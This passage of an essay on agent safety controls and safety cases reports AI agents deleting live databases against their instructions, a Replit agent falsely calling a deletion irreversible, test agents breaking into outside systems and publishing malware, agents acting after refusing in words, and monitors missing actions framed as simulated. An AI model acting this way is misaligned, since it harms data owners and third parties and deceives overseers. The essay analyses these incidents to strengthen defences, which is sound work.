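More specific tools reduced rule violations even without checks. An earlier version of the medical agent had two general tools that could send almost any request to the records system, and it broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs. Replacing them with eight specific tools reduced this to 23%, although the agent also completed slightly fewer tasks (59% instead of 64%).

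### Refusals that do not hold and loops that do not end

Some failures occur because the software relies on the model to end a run. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes an experiment with seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model could read and write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. Two of the four tasks were dilemmas, such as whether to move a patient up a waiting list to save a child. The third was a request to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a harmless calculation.

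Six of the seven models objected in words to deleting the record, but four of those six then used their tools. In one run, the agent called the request unethical, read the database several times and then tried to run code to delete the record. The paper calls this safety drift. Its scoring counted any tool call as unsafe, so some of the four models may not have attempted the deletion.

The experiment also counted livelocks, defined as three or more identical tool calls in a row. These occurred in 9 of the 28 runs in which agents started work without first reflecting on the ethics of the request. Eight of the nine were in the dilemmas and the deletion task. In the harmless task, one agent calculated a company's average profit correctly and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns.

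Each model attempted each task only once in this mode, and all the models are old, so the numbers don't measure how often current agents drift or loop. But they do show that an agent can refuse in text and still act.

The paper proposes a layer of software that compares each tool call with what the agent has already refused, tracks the results of past calls and can end the run. When the researchers replayed the recorded cases of drift, their detection code flagged the unsafe call before the first change in every case. The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds because they took that code from the program that had scored the runs and never tested the layer on a live agent.

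Counting identical calls passes all five tests, but recognising a refusal in free text requires judgement. A designer could avoid that judgement by requiring the model to refuse through a special tool call. Ordinary code could then recognise the refusal and withdraw the other tools for that request.

### Limits on calls, time and spending

An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill before anyone notices. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that reconciled accounts at a financial company, a case taken from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. The tool that should have formatted a corrupted value failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. Although no attacker was involved, the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

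That works out to roughly $3.30 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. A limit of 300 calls would have stopped the agent in just over a minute, after it had spent about $1,000. A daily spending report would have arrived too late to stop it.

A spending limit has to stop the agent's work when it is reached. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a smaller case at the billing company Maxio. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent's account charged the chief executive's card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero. The account's settings included a $1,000 figure, but it did not limit spending.

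Designers have to decide what to count. A detector for identical calls misses a loop in which the agent changes one word each time. A limit on total calls catches that loop but may cut off a long, legitimate job. A time limit helps when the agent is waiting for a service that never answers, and a daily limit catches an agent that restarts after reaching its per-run limit. The software should reserve part of the budget so that it can finish or reverse a half-completed transaction and hand over to a person.

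The same limits work against attackers. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study in which attackers drew agents into long chains of tool calls, raising the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agents still completed their tasks, and filters on prompts and outputs did not catch the attacks. At that rate, a query that normally costs 10 cents would cost about $66. A limit of $1 per query would stop it without anyone having to determine whether the cause was an attack or an agent's error.

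### Deleted databases

Limits on calls do little to help when a single call causes all the damage. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

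*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab and published by the hosting company, Railway, reports that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer and that the token gave it access to everything in the account. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's founder blamed these surrounding systems more than the model, because a single call could delete the data and the backups without confirmation.

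Railway recovered the data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and began reviewing how it presents access levels to users.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted live data belonging to SaaStr, a business community for software founders. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database during development and had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change the code. Replit responded with a different control, giving developers a separate database to work on, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now states in its documentation that later changes in development don't directly modify live data.

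The Replit agent also reported that the deletion was irreversible, but the company restored the data from a backup (SFist, 2025). A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The fifth test therefore applies to recovery as well as prevention.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Keep the agent away from data its task does not need | Someone has to choose the narrow option |
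| Separate test and live databases | Confine most mistakes to test data | Some tasks require live data |
| Confirmation by a person | Stops a deletion that nobody wanted | People approve requests out of habit |
| Delayed deletion | Gives the owner time to undo it | The agent may overwrite data instead |
| Backups in a separate place | Allow recovery from any cause | Changes since the last backup are lost |

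These accidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. These news reports cannot show how often such deletions happen, and some rest on one person's account.

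The speed of these deletions suggests that having a person watch the screen is inadequate supervision. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In another case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such accidents are failures of tools, not of agents. The post appeared on the blog of Prisma, a database software company that has changed its own tool to refuse the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents. The argument is sound as advice about where to put the safeguard, but it goes too far as an explanation, because the PocketOS agent chose a deletion that its instructions prohibited. Railway's delay seems more robust than Prisma's refusal, because the delay applies to everyone, while the refusal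 works only if the software recognises that the caller is an agent.

### Test agents that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The models' task was to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also did not define which systems belonged to the exercise. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

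The intended boundary, "no connection to an outside address", would have passed all five tests. It is precise, network software can detect each attempt before any data leaves, dropping the connection is safe, and enforcement does not depend on the model's judgment. But the boundary existed only in the prompt and in people's assumptions. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

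Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes controls that the company has since adopted or required of its partners. Most are ordinary engineering:

- The test environment can connect only to the model itself, unless a test needs more, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The prompt lists what is in scope and tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
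- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it is not.
- A monitor can block an action, end the run and alert a person.

The second control addresses a hazard the testers created themselves. A model that has been told it is offline has some reason to infer that any website it reaches is simulated.

That excuse has limits. Anthropic's first report on the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The September assessment revised this view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task.

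The models responded differently to evidence. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it was much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

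Isolation would have prevented the harm, but it would not have changed this conduct. Anthropic relies on training to do that. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. These are not rates for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions.

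The assessment also provides unusually direct evidence for the fifth test. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Even so, a monitor that checks actions can miss an entire incident. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like a normal exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

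Even when a system has an isolation boundary, a model can escape through flaws in the software that enforces it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A more capable model is more likely to find such flaws.

### Whether the preventable failures matter

A critic could accept all of this and still object that engineers are preventing the less important failures. A company can reverse a refund and usually restore a database, but it cannot undo an injury caused by bad advice. Reckless behaviour also becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, and a spending limit does not improve a model's judgement. Managers who see a good conformance score might even think the harder problems are under control. The 74% figure from Hong and colleagues, like a conformance score, counts trivial and vital rules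 equally.

Failures that are easy to prevent can still be serious, though the objection is right that ease of prevention and importance are different. For example, code could enforce medical rules about the correct units for a drug dose. A leaked home address can put someone in danger, and PocketOS's customers lost access to their booking records.

Preventable failures also seem to be common. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, and a collection of cases does not give a rate, but the violation rates that Hong and colleagues measured support the same conclusion.

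These controls act on effects, whatever the cause, so engineers do not have to predict which cause will occur. Railway's 48-hour delay protects a customer from a confused agent, a thief with a stolen token and a tired engineer. A block on outside connections stops data from leaving through them, whether the agent made a mistake, followed injected instructions or pursued its task recklessly.

This argument covers only harm that has to pass through a tool or a network connection. The advice about the sparking kettle does harm as text, and blocking the agent's text would mean shutting down the service. The other controls help indirectly here. If code handles refunds, permissions and deletions, the retailer can reserve its learned monitors and human reviewers for the replies that code cannot check.

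## Safety cases for whole pipelines

A retailer that has put checks on refunds, permissions and outgoing emails still has to decide whether they are enough. Each check has gaps, and a list of checks doesn't show whether the same leak could get through all of them. Safety engineers decide this with a safety case, a structured argument about the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

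### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. The context specifies what the claim covers, such as the version of the model and the tools it can use. The argument explains why the main claim would be true if a set of smaller claims were all true. Evidence, such as test results, proofs and inspection records, supports the smallest claims. A defeater is a reason why part of the argument might fail.

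The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Because safety cases can be so long, engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common way to do this, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram holds a step of the argument and a circle holds a piece of evidence. Arrows connect each claim to its support, and a hollow diamond marks an unfinished part.

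An extension of GSN adds two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to a claim, such as a complaint from a customer who received a stranger's address. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true, such as a discovery that none of the retailer's test customers had ever ordered a gift.

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, which they recommend for AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). It allows only five kinds of step: making a claim more precise, substituting one claim for another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating a value and attaching evidence. The smaller claims should logically guarantee the larger one, and a side-claim states the conditions for this, such as that a list of parts is complete. The writer of a case must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk.

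Bloomfield and Rushby also want to know how much a piece of evidence adds. One measure they suggest, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. Suppose the retailer runs 500 test conversations and finds no leak. An agent that leaks once in 50,000 conversations would pass this test 99% of the time, but one that leaks once in 5,000 would pass it 90% of the time. The ratio is only 1.1, so a manager who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be 52% confident of having the better agent.

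### A case for the retailer's agent

The retailer could claim that the agent discloses personal data to an unauthorised person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. This is better than claiming that no customer's data reaches another person, which would forbid giving the courier a delivery address and would not cover a friend who received a gift, because the friend is not a customer. That claim is also absolute, and no argument that relies on a learned monitor can support an absolute claim. The context would name the model version and the three tools. It would exclude thefts at the model provider, which the retailer has to consider separately.

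The next table splits the claim into five parts, each with evidence that the retailer could collect and one defeater.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule enforcement | The agent can open an order only after an account holder entitled to see it logs in | A proof that the monitor rejects other lookups, and tests that no call bypasses it | A former partner still knows the password |
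| Data-flow checks | The email tool refuses text based on data that the recipient may not read | An audit of the labels, and trial emails about gift orders | A complaint with a single label mentions a neighbour's illness |
| Monitoring | A learned monitor catches most leaks that the labels miss | Its detection rate on staged leaks | Real leaks look different from staged ones |
| Fallback | After a block, the customer gets a scripted reply without personal data | Tests in which engineers trigger each check and disconnect the model | The employee who takes over pastes the blocked text into a new email |
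| Operation | Staff retest the agent after every change and act on reports of leaks | Records of changes, and practice drills | The provider changes the model without telling the retailer |

Some of these defeaters lead to design changes. The retailer can put employees' emails through the same checks as the agent's, and it can pay for a model version that the provider promises not to change. It can ask for a code from the customer's phone before showing an order, which would stop most former partners. The doubt about staged leaks is harder to remove. Testers can make the staged leaks more varied, but they cannot show that they have thought of every kind, so a named person at the retailer has to accept the remaining risk.

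The side-claim that the five parts together cover every way the agent could disclose data is false. The agent's logs contain customers' addresses, and none of the five claims restricts which employees can read them. The retailer needs a sixth claim about access to the logs. A reviewer who checked each row of the table separately would probably miss this omission.

Some claims can also be supported more strongly than others. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Showing that the core does not contain enough fissile material is much more convincing than calculating that an explosion is improbable. Similarly, the retailer could have the lookup tool leave out the friend's address, and the safety case would then not need an estimate of how often a monitor would catch a leak.

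### What testing alone can show

A safety case has to state how safe the system is and how confident its writers are of that figure. Suppose the agent leaks in a share p of conversations, and that each conversation is an independent trial. The chance of seeing no leak in n conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 20 is about 3, the bound is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that p is under 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations without a leak. A test plan that allows one leak needs about 47,000 conversations, and one that allows two needs about 63,000.

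Even if this claim holds, a retailer whose agent handles a million conversations a year could have up to 100 leaks a year. To claim less than one leak a year, the retailer would need three million clean conversations.

The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every leak. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. A retailer could generate 30,000 conversations from 100 templates, but if the agent leaks only on a type of order that no template contains, the tests will never expose the fault. The bound doesn't hold against attackers, because someone who finds a message that causes a leak will send it again.

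Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so testers cannot treat the steps as independent trials. The retailer can avoid this problem by counting each whole conversation as one trial, unless the agent carries memories from one conversation to the next.

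Changing the model, its tools or its prompt resets the count, because the earlier conversations tested a different system. The new version may leak less, but 30,000 clean conversations with the old one do not establish that. A change in use can also invalidate the result, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the agent leaks in 1 in 1,000 conversations about gifts and never otherwise. If those conversations make up 5% of the total, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000, which meets the target. If they make up 40% in December, the rate rises to 1 in 2,500.

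The retailer has a million conversations a year, so it receives 30,000 in 11 days. It could run a new model on copies of these conversations without sending the model's emails, then have people read the emails. At a minute per conversation, the reading would take 500 hours for every update. A proof about the login check still holds after a model update, so an update invalidates less of the evidence in a safety case that relies mostly on such proofs.

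### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers often use a safety integrity level to set the target for a safeguard. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels. The table gives the standard's limits for a safeguard that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve. The last column applies the 3/n rule.

| Level | The safeguard must fail less often than | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
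|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 times | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 times | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 times | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 times | 30,000 |

Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers choose the level after a risk assessment and then work out how much the safeguard must reduce the risk. Suppose the retailer's agent would leak in 1 in 500 conversations without any checks. To reach 1 in 10,000, the checks must reduce leaks by a factor of 20, so they may miss at most one leak in 20. This reduction falls within level 1, and the retailer could demonstrate it by staging about 60 leaks and showing that the checks catch them all.

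This approach takes 60 trials instead of 30,000, but the retailer must also establish the figure of 1 in 500, and the staged leaks must resemble the agent's real ones. If each of the two figures has 95% confidence, the retailer can be sure of only 90% confidence in the combination.

The comparison with IEC 61508 is loose, because the limits in the table apply to safeguards needed no more than once a year. A check that examines every email would come under a separate scale, which counts dangerous failures per hour. Each level also prescribes development methods. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers cannot achieve something like one failure in a billion hours by trying harder with everyday methods.

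Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between integrity levels and the levels that AI companies use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. They suggest that industry standards for the separate hazards behind the companies' levels would make the process clearer, although they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels. The parallel is limited because an AI company's level depends mainly on what a model can do, while an integrity level sets how dependable a safeguard must be. The retailer could not use Anthropic's levels to work out how often its email check can be allowed to fail.

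Meeting a numerical target may not be enough either. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the responsible person must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Removing the friend's address from the lookup tool costs almost nothing, so the retailer should do it even if the agent already meets the target of 1 in 10,000.

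### Whether agents need three layers of guarantees

The safety case also has to combine the parts into one conclusion. Bensalem and colleagues argued in May 2026 that any safe agent needs three layers of checks, each with its own probability of success. The layers, which they call user, operational and functional, cover the meaning of a plan, the environment and the dynamics of carrying it out.

Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The meaning layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings, and would reject a plan that left out the water. The environment layer then finds that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and blocks that visit. It lets the robot use a dim corridor only below a certain speed. The dynamics layer controls the robot's movement, stopping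 it for a resident in the corridor and limiting the force of its arm.

Each layer has a contract, which promises a result if certain assumptions hold. The promise of one layer supplies the assumption of the next, so the dynamics layer can rely on the speed limit that the environment layer has set. If M, E and D stand for the three layers keeping their promises, the chance that all of them do is

P(safe) = P(M) × P(E | M) × P(D | M and E)

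This formula holds however the failures overlap. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate it with assumed success rates of 95% for meaning, 90% for environment and 92% for dynamics, which give a P(safe) of at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2, or 77%.

Their other figures contain mistakes. They assume that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, add the three overlaps to 77%, and present the resulting 83.0% as another lower bound. It is an upper bound, because the full formula also subtracts the 0.4% of runs in which all three layers fail, which gives their exact figure of 82.6%. They then use the product formula to get 85.7%, which they also present as exact. The two results differ because the conditional probabilities in the product, 94% and 96%, are inconsistent with the other assumptions. The correct values are 91.6% and 94.9%, which give 82.6% again. These mistakes do not affect the formula,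 but they show how easily plausible inputs can make a system look safer than it is.

The claim that three layers are necessary is weaker than it sounds, because the proof rules out a working design with fewer layers almost by definition. It assumes that a system must check meaning before the agent observes the world, can check the environment only after observation, and can check dynamics only during movement. If a single component did all three checks in turn, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries.

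The assumption about meaning also fits the retailer badly, because whether an email complies with the privacy policy depends on the order record, which the agent reads partway through its run. Bensalem and colleagues classify AGENT-C as a check on meaning, but AGENT-C's rule for order details looks up the owner in the shop's database. The retailer's agent also has no moving parts for a dynamics layer to control. The argument from physical movement would no longer apply if "dynamics" were stretched to cover delayed and duplicated refunds.

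The idea of contracts is useful even without the three layers. The retailer's data-flow check assumes that the login check has identified the right person. If a former partner logs in with an old password, the labels allow them to receive the order details. The password defeater therefore undermines two rows of the table, which is not obvious until someone writes down what each row assumes. The retailer should also write down any common-cause failure that could defeat a monitor and its backup together.

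Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably for language-model agents, and that updating the model requires new estimates. They describe their formulas as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

### Published cases, standards and regulators

Most published safety cases for language models are sketches, or templates such as those in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes closer to a case for a product in use. Its example is a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

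The case was written as part of a trial of the method, to help a manager decide whether to fund further work. Its conclusion is that a full case would be possible once RobotCorp had added the specified controls and collected the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

Testing alone could hardly support such a claim. If each trial were a three-month deployment, 30,000 clean trials would take 7,500 years of operation. If the agent performed 10,000 tasks in three months, the permitted rate of harm would be about 1 in 100 million tasks, and the company would need about 300 million clean tasks. Including future updates makes the claim even harder to support. Nobody can test a version that does not exist yet, so the evidence for that part has to be about how RobotCorp vets an update before using it.

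Standards bodies and regulators have gone further in older industries. Yu and colleagues list several standards that promote assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, such as ISO 26262 for cars, UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. The US regulators of medicines and road safety also promote assurance cases, and British regulations from 1992 require them for offshore installations.

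According to Feakins and colleagues, frontier AI has no comparable set of standards from which developers could derive safety requirements. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on them in 2024. A retailer can borrow these methods, but a standard for cars will not specify an acceptable rate of leaked addresses.

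Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. By the same reasoning, a model provider cannot write the retailer's safety case, because it does not know which records the agent can read or who receives its emails. The provider can supply evidence for parts of the case, such as a commitment to keep a model version unchanged and give notice before withdrawing it.

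### Criticism of frontier developers' cases

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly use safety cases to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues argue that these cases leave out much of what makes the established safety-case method work.

Their main objection is that the safety argument starts too late. A developer typically builds a model, tests it and then argues for its release on the grounds that the tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft, they argue, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is retired.

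Feakins and colleagues also criticise particular safety cases. One influential paper defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves out smaller harms such as a model that flatters users and reinforces their biases. Another cites test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but does not explain why those results would establish the claim. Developers often justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues point out that this record does not justify safety cases if developers do not adopt the techniques behind it.

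The researchers they criticise have some answers. Clymer and colleagues, whose paper defined catastrophe, say that they deliberately focused on deployment decisions and that others could extend their framework to training. Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute discuss steps during development and list many open problems. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear what safety cases for frontier AI would look like. It is a little unfair to judge such early sketches as finished cases. A defender could also argue that developers need a way to decide whether to release a model, even if nobody started a safety case at the design stage.

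Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risks. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development.

The critics seem to be right about timing, at least for the retailer. Engineers can easily remove the friend's address from the lookup tool while they are designing it. If they start the safety case the week before launch, they are more likely to add another monitor.

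Feakins and colleagues include a worked safety case in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. They divide this claim between two hazards. The model could give people information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each hazard, they argue that there are enough controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The controls on weapons information include filtering the training data, verifying users' identities and monitoring outputs.

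The case shows how to arrange an argument, but not that any model is safe. Much of its evidence contains placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful outputs after filtering, and Feakins and colleagues don't choose between two definitions of deceptive alignment. Their lowest-level claims also rest directly on results, much like the claim about cyberattacks that they criticise. Even if a real number replaced the X, a reader would need an argument for why that decrease is enough.

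### Bias and cases written after the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby write that the assurance of AI can fail by addressing the wrong risks, using methods too weak for the right ones, or not communicating its claims to the people affected. They worry most about the choice of risks and requirements because of aviation's accident record. They report that accidents of modern aircraft came from faulty requirements, and none from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. In the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The retailer would make a similar mistake if its checks protected customers perfectly but ignored the people they send gifts to.

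They also found that the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024 relied on weak evidence, such as attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour. When tests revealed a problem, the usual remedy was to adjust the model instead of adding an independent check, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

Even a well-organised case can mislead if its writers want a particular answer. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the main hazards in assurance to be complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Feakins and colleagues use the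 review's term, "paper safety", for cases that only approve a decision somebody has already made.

Statistics offer little protection against this. Suppose the retailer has announced a launch date and its agent leaks in exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations, so it does not meet the target. A test of 30,000 conversations will wrongly pass it about 5% of the time. If the team makes a cosmetic change after each failed test and retests, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%. A safety case that includes only the successful test would look sound. The team can avoid this by setting the claim, the test and the pass mark in advance, and by reporting every attempt.

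Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for reasons to reject a safety case, and sometimes writing a counter-case to show that the system is unsafe. The retailer could give this job to somewho gains nothing from the launch. That person might start with the claim that the agent will leak a gift recipient's address within a month, then try to cause the leak.

Outside reviewers help only if they can follow the argument. Yu and colleagues describe reviewers who have to find it in hundreds of pages and may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. The team tested four language models as reviewers, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models found some real weaknesses but also invented facts and made comments too general to be useful, so the team concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Newer models may do better, though a reviewing model could still miss the same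 problems as the agent.

Because any safety case may be wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much harm a bad decision would cause before somebody noticed, and whether anyone could reverse it. The retailer could first offer its agent to 1% of customers. If the true leak rate were 1 in 500, there would be about 20 leaks in a year instead of 2,000, and fewer if the retailer investigated the first complaint.
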